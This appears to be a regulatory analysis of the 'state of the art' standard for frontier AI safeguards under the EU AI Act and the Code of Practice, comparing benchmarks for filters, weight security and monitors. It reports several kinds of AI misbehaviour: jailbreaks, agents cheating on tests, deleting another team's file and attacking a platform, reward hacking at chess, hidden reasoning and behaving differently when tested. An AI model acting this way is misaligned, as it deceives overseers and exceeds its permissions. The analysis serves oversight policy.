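Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. According to the text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers' technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers must take into account the limitations of each type of content, the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

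In non-binding guidelines on this article, the European Commission (2026) repeats its definition from the standardisation request. It adds that providers do not have to use solutions that are not yet developed or available on the market, but must keep adapting their own as the technology evolves. Technical feasibility is objective and does not depend on a provider's resources. A six-person start-up therefore cannot claim that a watermark is technically infeasible because it has no staff to install one.

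The guidelines consider cost separately, comparing it with what a measure would add. Suppose a public image generator labels each file's metadata, and the label survives in 40% of the images that people share (the percentages here are invented). Adding a watermark to the image itself would raise this to 90%. A car's navigation system also generates images, but they never leave the dashboard, so a watermark would add almost nothing. The guidelines accept metadata alone in cases like the car, provided that the product effectively prevents the output from leaving it. The image generator's provider would need a much stronger justification for using metadata alone.

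This is the same approach as weighing the cost of a security measure against the risk it reduces. For some industrial and business applications, the Commission's guidelines require no marking at all. In this respect they go further than the EDPB, which does not accept cost as a ground for leaving out data protection by design. To qualify for the exemption, the output must be strictly technical, only a limited number of professionals inside the organisations concerned may see it, and it must not be meant for use outside those organisations. The exemption is defensible because hardly anyone could be deceived, but it rests on the small benefit of marking at least as much as on the cost.

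### The most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Systemic risks are those that are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the EU market or society at large. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

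The Act applies the state of the art to the tests, not to the safeguards. Article 32 of the GDPR does roughly the reverse, using it to judge the protective measures themselves. "Reflecting" the state of the art is also a stricter requirement than "taking into account" the state of the art, because a provider that considered the best tests and then chose weaker ones would not have complied. But the tests must also be "standardised", which is hard to reconcile with reflecting the state of the art because the newest methods often have not been standardised.

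Most of the detail comes from the Safety and Security Chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code, while xAI has signed only this chapter. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

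Signatories of the Code do not enjoy a presumption of conformity, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that they do (2025). Article 55 reserves the presumption for providers that comply with a harmonised standard. Until such a standard exists, providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

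### The Code's definition

The Glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines "best practice", in turn, as the methods that providers of these models accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something even more innovative.

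The Code has three levels, which do not correspond to the German ones. Even its lowest level is demanding, because it depends on the views of a handful of leading developers rather than those of most practitioners.

| Text | State of the art | Approximate place on the three-level test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as the Commission defines the term for Articles 8 and 50(2) | Developed capability accepted as good practice | Between the lowest level and the middle |
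| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | Most effective technology on the market | Middle |
| The Code | Forefront of research, governance and technology | Between the middle and the highest level |

The Code's benchmark is higher than the GDPR's mainly because it doesn't require a method to be available on the market. Suppose a laboratory publishes a new method for detecting that a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and uses it on its own models, but nobody sells it. A signatory of the Code probably could not ignore this method, although a hospital could ignore an equivalent security method under Article 32. The Code's benchmark is still lower than the state of science and technology, since the Glossary allows for methods more advanced than the benchmark, and a provider can hardly adopt a method that nobody can yet put into practice.

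The definition does not mention how well a measure works, so a new but poor method could count as being at the forefront. "Beyond best practice" should therefore mean more effective, not merely newer, which fits the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. Read literally, the definition also means that a method stops being state of the art once all providers accept it as best practice. Selzer's formula for the GDPR has the same problem. Under both, a method should be able to count as best practice and state of the art at once.

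Article 55 itself may not require as much as the Code. A provider that has not signed the Code could point to the Commission's less demanding definition. But the Commission wrote that definition for high-risk systems and has extended it to Article 50(2), and both provisions refer to the *generally acknowledged* state of the art. Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged", which supports a higher standard.

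California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, instead requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks. These reflect what the industry already agrees on, whereas the Code's state of the art goes beyond that.

### How the Code uses the term

Recital (a) of the Code comes closest to a general rule. Under it, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The recital contains only this strict exception, whereas under the GDPR an organisation can justify a weaker measure by its cost, as long as the risk remains tolerable.

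For example, if a small model does no better than random guessing on a basic biology test, the provider may not need an expensive experiment with human participants to rule out that the model would help anyone build a biological weapon. If the model answers as well as a trained virologist, the basic test cannot rule this out. The word "often" leaves some flexibility, and a recital is weaker than a commitment, but a provider that chooses a less advanced method should expect to explain why. Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep track of its justifications and give them on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

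The Code's binding commitments for signatories apply the term mainly to how a provider studies and manages risk:

- **The safety framework.** Each provider must adopt a state-of-the-art document that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must review the framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident casts doubt on it. Updates must keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art".
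- **Elicitation**, or getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model and to stop it from deliberately underperforming. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it.
- **Testing of safeguards.** Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to examine whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them and whether they are likely to become less effective.

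The same standard applies to modelling and estimating risks. Samwald and colleagues instead require safeguards, such as filters on a model's outputs, to be "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The state of the art applies to safeguards only indirectly, through recital (a) and the Glossary. This order of priorities is sensible because a provider can judge whether a filter is good enough only if its tests can find the filter's gaps.

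### Security measures and small firms

To protect models against theft, the Code lists measures instead of setting a general benchmark. A provider first defines which attackers its security must withstand, including at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It then implements the measures in Appendix 4. Many of these would be familiar to a data protection authority, such as multi-factor authentication, regular software updates and endpoint detection. Others are more specialised, such as checking training data for signs of tampering.

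Under Measure 6.2, a provider may depart from any of the listed measures if it achieves the same objective another way, and it must justify the alternative in its report on the model. The Code's examples of reasons to depart are the provider's organisation and digital infrastructure. Cost could presumably be another reason, but only for choosing a different measure, because the provider must still achieve the objective. A company certified under ISO 27001 has more freedom, because it may accept a risk that the Code would require it to address.

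The Code does not list the cost of implementation as a factor. Its references to resources are mostly about what providers must supply, such as enough staff and computing power for testing. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Recital (c) requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the systemic risk, not to the provider's budget. A cheaper method is welcome if it works at least as well, and recital (f) treats such efficiency as an advance in the state of the art.

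Small and medium-sized firms can comply in simpler ways. They may put less detail in their reports, assign risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators. These concessions do not lower the level of safety they must reach. The ICO takes the same view of small organisations under the UK GDPR.

### When the state of the art is not enough

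Measure 4.2 allows a provider to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the provider has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The provider sets its criteria in advance, normally as measurable levels of capability, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risks are not acceptable, the provider must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and then reassess the risks.

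Suppose a provider will release a model only if skilled attackers obtain dangerous biological instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. It installs the best safeguards anyone knows of, and the attackers still succeed in 5 of 1,000. The provider has reached the state of the art but is still not allowed to release the model. It could limit access to vetted users, if that brings the risk below its threshold, or wait until better safeguards exist. It cannot justify release by arguing that better safeguards would be expensive or that competitors have nothing better.

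The result resembles the strictest level in the Kalkar decision, under which an authority must refuse a reactor licence if the necessary precautions are not yet feasible. The important difference is that a licensing authority judged the reactor, whereas the provider judges its own model against criteria it wrote itself. A provider that had chosen a threshold of 1 in 100 could have released the same model with the same safeguards.

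CSET sees a partial remedy in requiring providers to set their criteria beforehand, so that they cannot adjust them when a release is due. This is somewhat optimistic, because a provider may update its framework without approval, though it must record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Code also requires a provider to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that justification. But neither the Act nor the Code contains a number that the Office could check it against.

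## What a state-of-the-art benchmark for frontier AI safeguards could mean

The AI Act and the Code leave open how well a safeguard must work, so an authority that wanted to hold AI developers to the state of the art would first have to choose a benchmark. It could compare a developer's filters with those of most competitors, those of the best competitor, what researchers have shown to be feasible, or a fixed test result. This choice would determine which companies have to improve, and by how much.

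### Four candidate benchmarks

In the table, a leader is a developer whose safeguards are among the strongest in use. A laggard offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

| Benchmark | Standard | What a leader must do | What a laggard must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | What most leading developers do | Nothing new, and it may cut back to the common level | Catch up with the majority |
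| Best deployed | The best safeguard any developer uses | Keep what it has | Match the leader, perhaps without knowing how the leader's safeguard works |
| Best feasible | The best safeguard that published research shows to be feasible | Adopt methods that nobody has deployed yet | Adopt the same methods, which could take it past today's leader |
| Measured performance | A set test result, whatever the method | Improve, if even its safeguards miss the required result | Reach the result by any means, including restricting access to the model |

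A benchmark based on common practice resembles the generally accepted rules of technology. It suits an industry with thousands of members better than one with the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs expected. A majority of those providers would be only three to eight companies, which could all decide to do little. In 2025, CSET cited a report that fewer than half of the firms reviewed had described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A provider held only to common practice could have skipped such tests.

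The best-deployed benchmark is closest to the EDPB's reading of the GDPR, and the best-feasible benchmark is closest to the Code's definition. A measured-performance benchmark could require the best result anyone has achieved, which at least one developer can meet. It could instead base the required result on the level of risk society is willing to tolerate, which might be a standard no developer can meet.

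### Filters and refusal training

An input filter checks a user's request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. Developers combine these methods. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for its newest models, covers safety training, resistance to "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's rules) and real-time safeguards as separate topics.

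The best public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of test results that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 54 models, it estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For biological misuse, the estimate is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical misuse, the estimates are 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively.

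Low success rates add up quickly over repeated attempts. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2.9% an attacker has an even chance after about 24 attempts, and at 6.2% after about 11. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The formula also leaves out the provider's ability to suspend an account, which it can do after the third suspicious request.

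Under the best-deployed benchmark, Google would have to cut its rate for biological misuse by more than half, while OpenAI would not have to change anything if no competitor did better. A performance threshold of one success in 1,000 attempts would rule out both models unless their providers added other protections, such as restricting who may use them. The rates also do not separate the effect of filters from that of refusal training, so a provider that lags behind cannot tell from them which one to improve.

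How well a filter performs in tests depends on who attacks it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find gaps. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. It completed the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons filters since April. Anthropic judged its own success. Still, if automated attackers can now match hundreds of people at finding jailbreaks, an unchanged filter that withstood the best tests of 2025 may not withstand those of 2026.

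Refusal training is also weaker when the public can download a model, because users can retrain their own copy to stop refusing. They can also run it without the filters. The Code (Samwald et al.) accounts for this by requiring safeguards to be robust enough for the way the provider releases the model. The same refusal training could therefore be adequate for a model that runs only on the provider's servers but inadequate for one that anyone can download.

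### Staged access

A provider can also offer a model to vetted users first, watch what they do with it, and then widen access. Any developer could do this now, without any scientific advance. Versions of this practice are hard to rank, though, because the strictest gives access to nobody, and few people would call that the best.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, often works with versions of models that the public cannot use. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models solved the exercise, AISI's hardest of this kind so far. The result shows what capabilities users would get if a provider released these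 models without safeguards, but it does not describe the public versions.

Of the four benchmarks, only measured performance gives full credit for staged access. A developer with mediocre filters that offers its model only to 200 vetted laboratories could expose the public to less risk than a developer with excellent filters and 100 million users. Under the best-deployed benchmark, an authority that compared filters alone would still find the first developer at fault.

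### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so the other safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a developer can probably stop.

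| RAND security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack whatever target is easy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state-backed attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The Code requires providers to tell the AI Office how far their security follows international standards or other guidance, and it names the RAND report as an example. The minimum outside attacker that providers must guard against under the Code, a well-funded group of ten professionals, closely matches the one at RAND's third security level.

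RAND's scale is a form of measured performance, since it describes which attackers must fail and leaves the method open. A developer can hire testers to imitate a criminal gang, but it cannot easily find out whether it would withstand a hostile intelligence service. A best-deployed benchmark is even harder to apply, because developers have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights. Much of the work on individual measures is ordinary IT security, though, so an authority can ask an AI developer about multi-factor authentication just as it would ask a hospital.

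Definitions of an attacker based on staff and money also go out of date. If the newest models can break into a carefully designed network on their own, ten professionals who use them can do far more in a few months than they could when the Code was published. A provider should therefore read the Code's minimum attacker as a group with current tools, which makes the requirement stricter every year even if the text stays the same.

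The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for public download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It also means that a less advanced developer's security duties depend on which models its competitors release for download.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Many developers watch for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including the reasoning it produces before it answers. This method is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers are therefore developing monitors that examine the numbers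 a model computes internally as it works.

One way to do this is to translate the numbers into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried information about them. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description may be misleading.

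Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team thinks they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned to practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), so use of these monitors may spread.

For now, a common-practice benchmark would not require any developer to use such a monitor. A best-deployed benchmark would require every competitor to match Anthropic's monitors despite their known weaknesses. The best-feasible benchmark would lead to much the same result, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained versions for popular open models. But success in one company's audit is weak evidence that the method will work in another company's product. An authority could reasonably expect leading developers to add such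 a monitor to their other safeguards, but it should not accept one as a replacement for a filter that has withstood years of attacks.

### What a ranking can establish

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal writes that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times.

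| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are good evidence of what developers can achieve. xAI could hardly argue that current technology makes frequent cheating unavoidable when other companies' models cheat in fewer than 5% of runs. Google could not argue this about Gemini 3.8 Flash either, because its own Gemini 4 Neon cheats about an eighth as often.

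The exact ranking matters less because it is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. An authority could rely on the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it should not fine a company for ranking fifth instead of third.

The results also depend on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. These figures do not contradict Gray Swan's, because the models and tasks differ, but neither set gives a general cheating rate. On Gray Swan's own test of resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest.

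Even the wording of a task can change the result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra to show "your ability" at chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added that "your own ability" meant what the model could work out for itself, it used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but a model that cheated half the time would play five honest games in a row only 3% of the time. The ambiguous instruction may therefore explain part of what looked like dishonesty. It does not excuse the model for failing to disclose the chess program, which it could have done under either reading.

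A low score may also overstate the safety of a model that recognises the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This helps against memorised answers, but less against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a likely test.

The ranking also doesn't show why OpenAI's models do better. The cause could be different training data, a better reward system or extra checks during the task. A developer that has to match the best safeguard already deployed needs to know what that safeguard is. One that has to keep its cheating rate below, say, 5% can choose its own method, but someone would still have to justify the 5%. An agent that handled 1,000 such tasks a day at a rate of 0.8% would cheat eight times a day, which may be tolerable when it sorts files but not when it manages a power grid.

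### How far the comparison with ordinary security holds

Under the GDPR, authorities can ask what the state of the art is because security measures are generally for sale, many organisations use them, experts can inspect them, and daily attacks show which ones fail. These conditions only partly hold for frontier AI safeguards.

An AI developer cannot buy Anthropic's filters or OpenAI's training methods the way a hospital can buy a login system from dozens of vendors, so it mostly has to build its own safeguards. The test for most of these safeguards should therefore be whether a competent developer could build them in a reasonable time from what others have published, rather than whether they are on the market. Market availability still works as a test for the products that protect weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code that makes building safeguards easier for companies with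 open models than for those whose models have a different design.

The small number of users is harder to overcome. When thousands of companies use a product, their combined experience reveals faults that no single buyer would notice, and no small group can decide what counts as normal. With a dozen developers, one company can shift common practice by changing its policy.

Experts can inspect frontier safeguards only if developers give them access. CSET criticised the Code for requiring providers to publish summaries of their safety documents only under limited conditions. But the Code also requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, though it makes exceptions for models that are no riskier than one already assessed. Providers may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Anthropic's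 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to go further and embed outside evaluators with roughly the same access as its internal risk teams. If other developers did the same, experts could compare safeguards across companies. Developers that lag behind could make that comparison only if the evaluators were free to share what they learned.

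Practice does reveal common failures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping their task and deception. The best-known failure of 2026 also involved a failed safeguard. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test in July, and agents taking part in the test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Developers can learn from such cases, much as other companies could learn from the attack on Advanced how harmful a missing second authentication factor can be.

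A clean record in practice provides almost no evidence that safeguards prevent rare disasters. If safeguards left a 20% chance each year that someone would use a model to cause a catastrophe, three years without one would still be slightly more likely than not (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Tests therefore matter much more here than under the GDPR, and if they are unreliable too, very little evidence remains. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has really exploited a flaw in the test.

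### Reference documents and who could keep them current

Several published documents could help an authority define good practice, but none sets a level of performance for safeguards.

- **ISO/IEC 42001** (2023) is a management-system standard for AI, built like ISO 27001, so a certified company can still have a weak filter.
- **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework** (2023) is voluntary and organises the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). A companion document from 2024 suggests actions against risks of generative AI, including help with chemical and biological weapons, but contains no pass mark.
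- **ETSI**, a European standards body, published a technical specification in 2025 on the security of AI models and systems. It sets baseline requirements, so it is closer to the generally accepted rules than to the state of the art.
- **The Frontier Model Forum**, an association of leading developers, publishes technical reports on testing and safeguards. These are closest to what the companies do, but the companies that would have to meet the benchmark also write the reports.

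RAND's report is more specific than any of these because it names the attackers a developer must stop. But it covers only weight theft and predates the models that can break into networks by themselves. The Code lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, though for now those standards will help more with procedures than with filters.

Whoever maintained a list of state-of-the-art safeguards would have to update it often. Gray Swan issued reports on five new models between 10 and 18 November 2026. TeleTrusT's two-year cycle would be far too slow, and a standards committee would be slower still. TeleTrusT's chart would also need another axis, because proof in practice means little for a safeguard against events that have never happened.

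Gray Swan tests quickly and pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. These business ties are a reason not to let one company define a legal standard, though they don't discredit its results.

The AI Office is the better candidate because signatories of the Code must send it their full safety frameworks and model reports, so it can compare safeguards that the companies hide from one another. It could commission tests from several bodies and publish the results after each major release. The public part of the list should state what each safeguard has to achieve and how well the best ones perform. Details of how the safeguards are built should go in a confidential part, because attackers would read the public one.

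### Should cost count when outsiders would bear the harm?

The Code does not name cost as a factor, but every developer has to decide when to stop spending on safeguards. Suppose a new safeguard costs €50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the catastrophe would cause €100 billion of harm (all figures here are invented). The expected benefit is 0.001 × €100 billion = €100 million a year, so society gains from the safeguard. Suppose also that the developer is worth €20 billion. It cannot lose more than that, however much harm it causes. Its own expected benefit is therefore at most 0.001 × €20 billion = €20 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it would reject the safeguard if it considered only its own finances.

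Those who want to keep cost as a factor can answer that the developer must count everyone's losses, as a clinic must count its patients' distress under Article 32. The calculation then supports the safeguard. But if the safeguard actually reduces the risk from 0.02% to 0.01%, the benefit falls to €10 million and the safeguard looks wasteful. Nobody can measure such probabilities to within a factor of ten, and the company that makes the estimate saves money if the estimated benefit is too low to justify the safeguard.

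The rule in the German bill for critical installations avoids this problem by comparing the effort with the consequences of a failure. But applied to a €100 billion catastrophe, it would justify almost any expense, even on safeguards that barely reduce the risk. A developer could not know when it had done enough, which was also Fraser and Bello y Villarino's objection to the first draft of the AI Act.

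It works better to set a limit on risk and consider the developer's costs only once the risk is below that limit. This is also the best reading of the EDPB's guidelines. The argument for such a limit is stronger for frontier AI than for personal data. Patients choose their clinic and can sue it, but the victims of an engineered epidemic may never have used the model and could not recover their losses from a bankrupt company.

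Safeguards also burden people other than the developer, and an authority should consider this when deciding which safeguard to require, even above the limit. Suppose users ask a model 10 million questions about biology each month, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones, many of them from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Blocking all biology questions would be cheaper for the developer but worse for everyone else. The Code therefore treats targeted methods, which reduce a biological risk while preserving useful biomedical abilities, as an advance in the state of the art, while acknowledging that they take more technical effort.

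### When the best available safeguard is too weak

Even the best safeguard may leave more risk than society should accept. The view that follows most naturally from the GDPR is that a developer that has done as much as anyone can has met the standard, and should not be blamed for lacking technology that does not exist. Supporters of this view can add that restraint may achieve little. If the most careful developer withholds its model and a careless one releases a similar model a month later, the public faces the same danger with worse safeguards.

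The opposing view is that a dangerous product is still dangerous even if it compares well with competitors' products. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that one can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Measure 4.2 of the Code reflects this view, as does the standard the Kalkar court applied to reactors, the highest of its three levels.

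The argument about careless competitors has some force, and the Code partly reflects it by exempting models weaker than a public one. But every developer can make this argument about every other, so if it were enough to justify a release, the most reckless company would set the standard for all. It also depends on the competitor's model being as capable and coming out anyway, which the developer is badly placed to judge because it has a financial interest in the answer. An authority should ask for evidence that a comparable model is already available, not just a prediction that one soon will be.

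Such comparisons can go wrong under the Code. A provider may avoid repeating some tests by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". A model can qualify as one without having passed the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before July 2025, the provider knows it well enough, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. That is tolerable for a modest update to an old model, but it would be a poor basis for a long series of comparisons in which each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. The Code guards against this problem only by requiring a margin of safety.

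The best available monitoring of frontier AI models could get worse from one year to the next if models write down less of their reasoning and tools for reading their internal activity do not improve fast enough. A developer could then keep up with the state of the art while becoming less able to detect misbehaviour. Data protection authorities, by contrast, assume that protection under the GDPR's "dynamic" state of the art improves with time, so a duty to keep up makes people safer. To reflect a decline in monitoring, a benchmark for AI safeguards would have to be tied to the risk itself.

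Such a benchmark needs a number for acceptable risk, because without one, no one can judge whether the best safeguard is good enough. CSET found in 2025 that acceptable levels of risk were "almost universally undefined" at the leading companies. If the best safeguard is not good enough, withholding release matters most for models that people can download, because a provider can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

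### Incentives to hide or avoid improvements

A benchmark that follows the industry's progress gives companies a reason to influence that progress. If the benchmark is common practice, a group of developers that dislikes an expensive safeguard can keep it out of the benchmark by not adopting it. They would not need an agreement, since each could see that the others had not adopted it either.

Under the "best deployed" benchmark, a leading developer might welcome the duty its safeguards create for others, because it could advertise its low jailbreak rate, keep the method secret and watch competitors struggle to match it. It might also hesitate to introduce a safeguard whose running costs could rise, because it could not easily remove the safeguard without falling below the standard it had set. Competitors would have an excuse for falling short as long as the method stayed secret, so an authority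 that enforced this benchmark would soon need the power to make leaders share their methods, or at least disclose them to the AI Office.

The best-feasible benchmark could also discourage research at AI companies, because a company might have to adopt a promising but costly method that its own researchers had published. It could avoid this by publishing less, or by not studying the question. The benchmark could discourage ambitious public goals too. Anthropic, for example, announced a target for testing its filters that it was not sure of reaching. If regulators treated such goals as evidence of what is feasible, cautious lawyers would advise developers to announce only what they had already achieved. The same concern arose when the ICO cited Advanced's own security policy against it.

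A benchmark based on measured performance rewards developers that find cheaper ways to reach the same result, and lets them keep their methods secret. But it also encourages them to train for the test and prefer lenient testers. Private test items, several independent testers and regular changes to the tests would reduce these problems but make results harder to compare over time.

Under the Code's recitals, which aim to promote improvement, more efficient methods merit "consideration for wider adoption", and providers are encouraged to share ways of testing models. Requiring only consideration is sensible, because a new safeguard should not become compulsory for everyone as soon as one company installs it. An authority could give competitors a fixed period, perhaps a year, to match the safeguard or show that another method works as well. It could also let developers try a safeguard without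 committing to keep it, so that a company that removes an experimental monitor because it raised too many false alarms is no worse off than one that never tried it.
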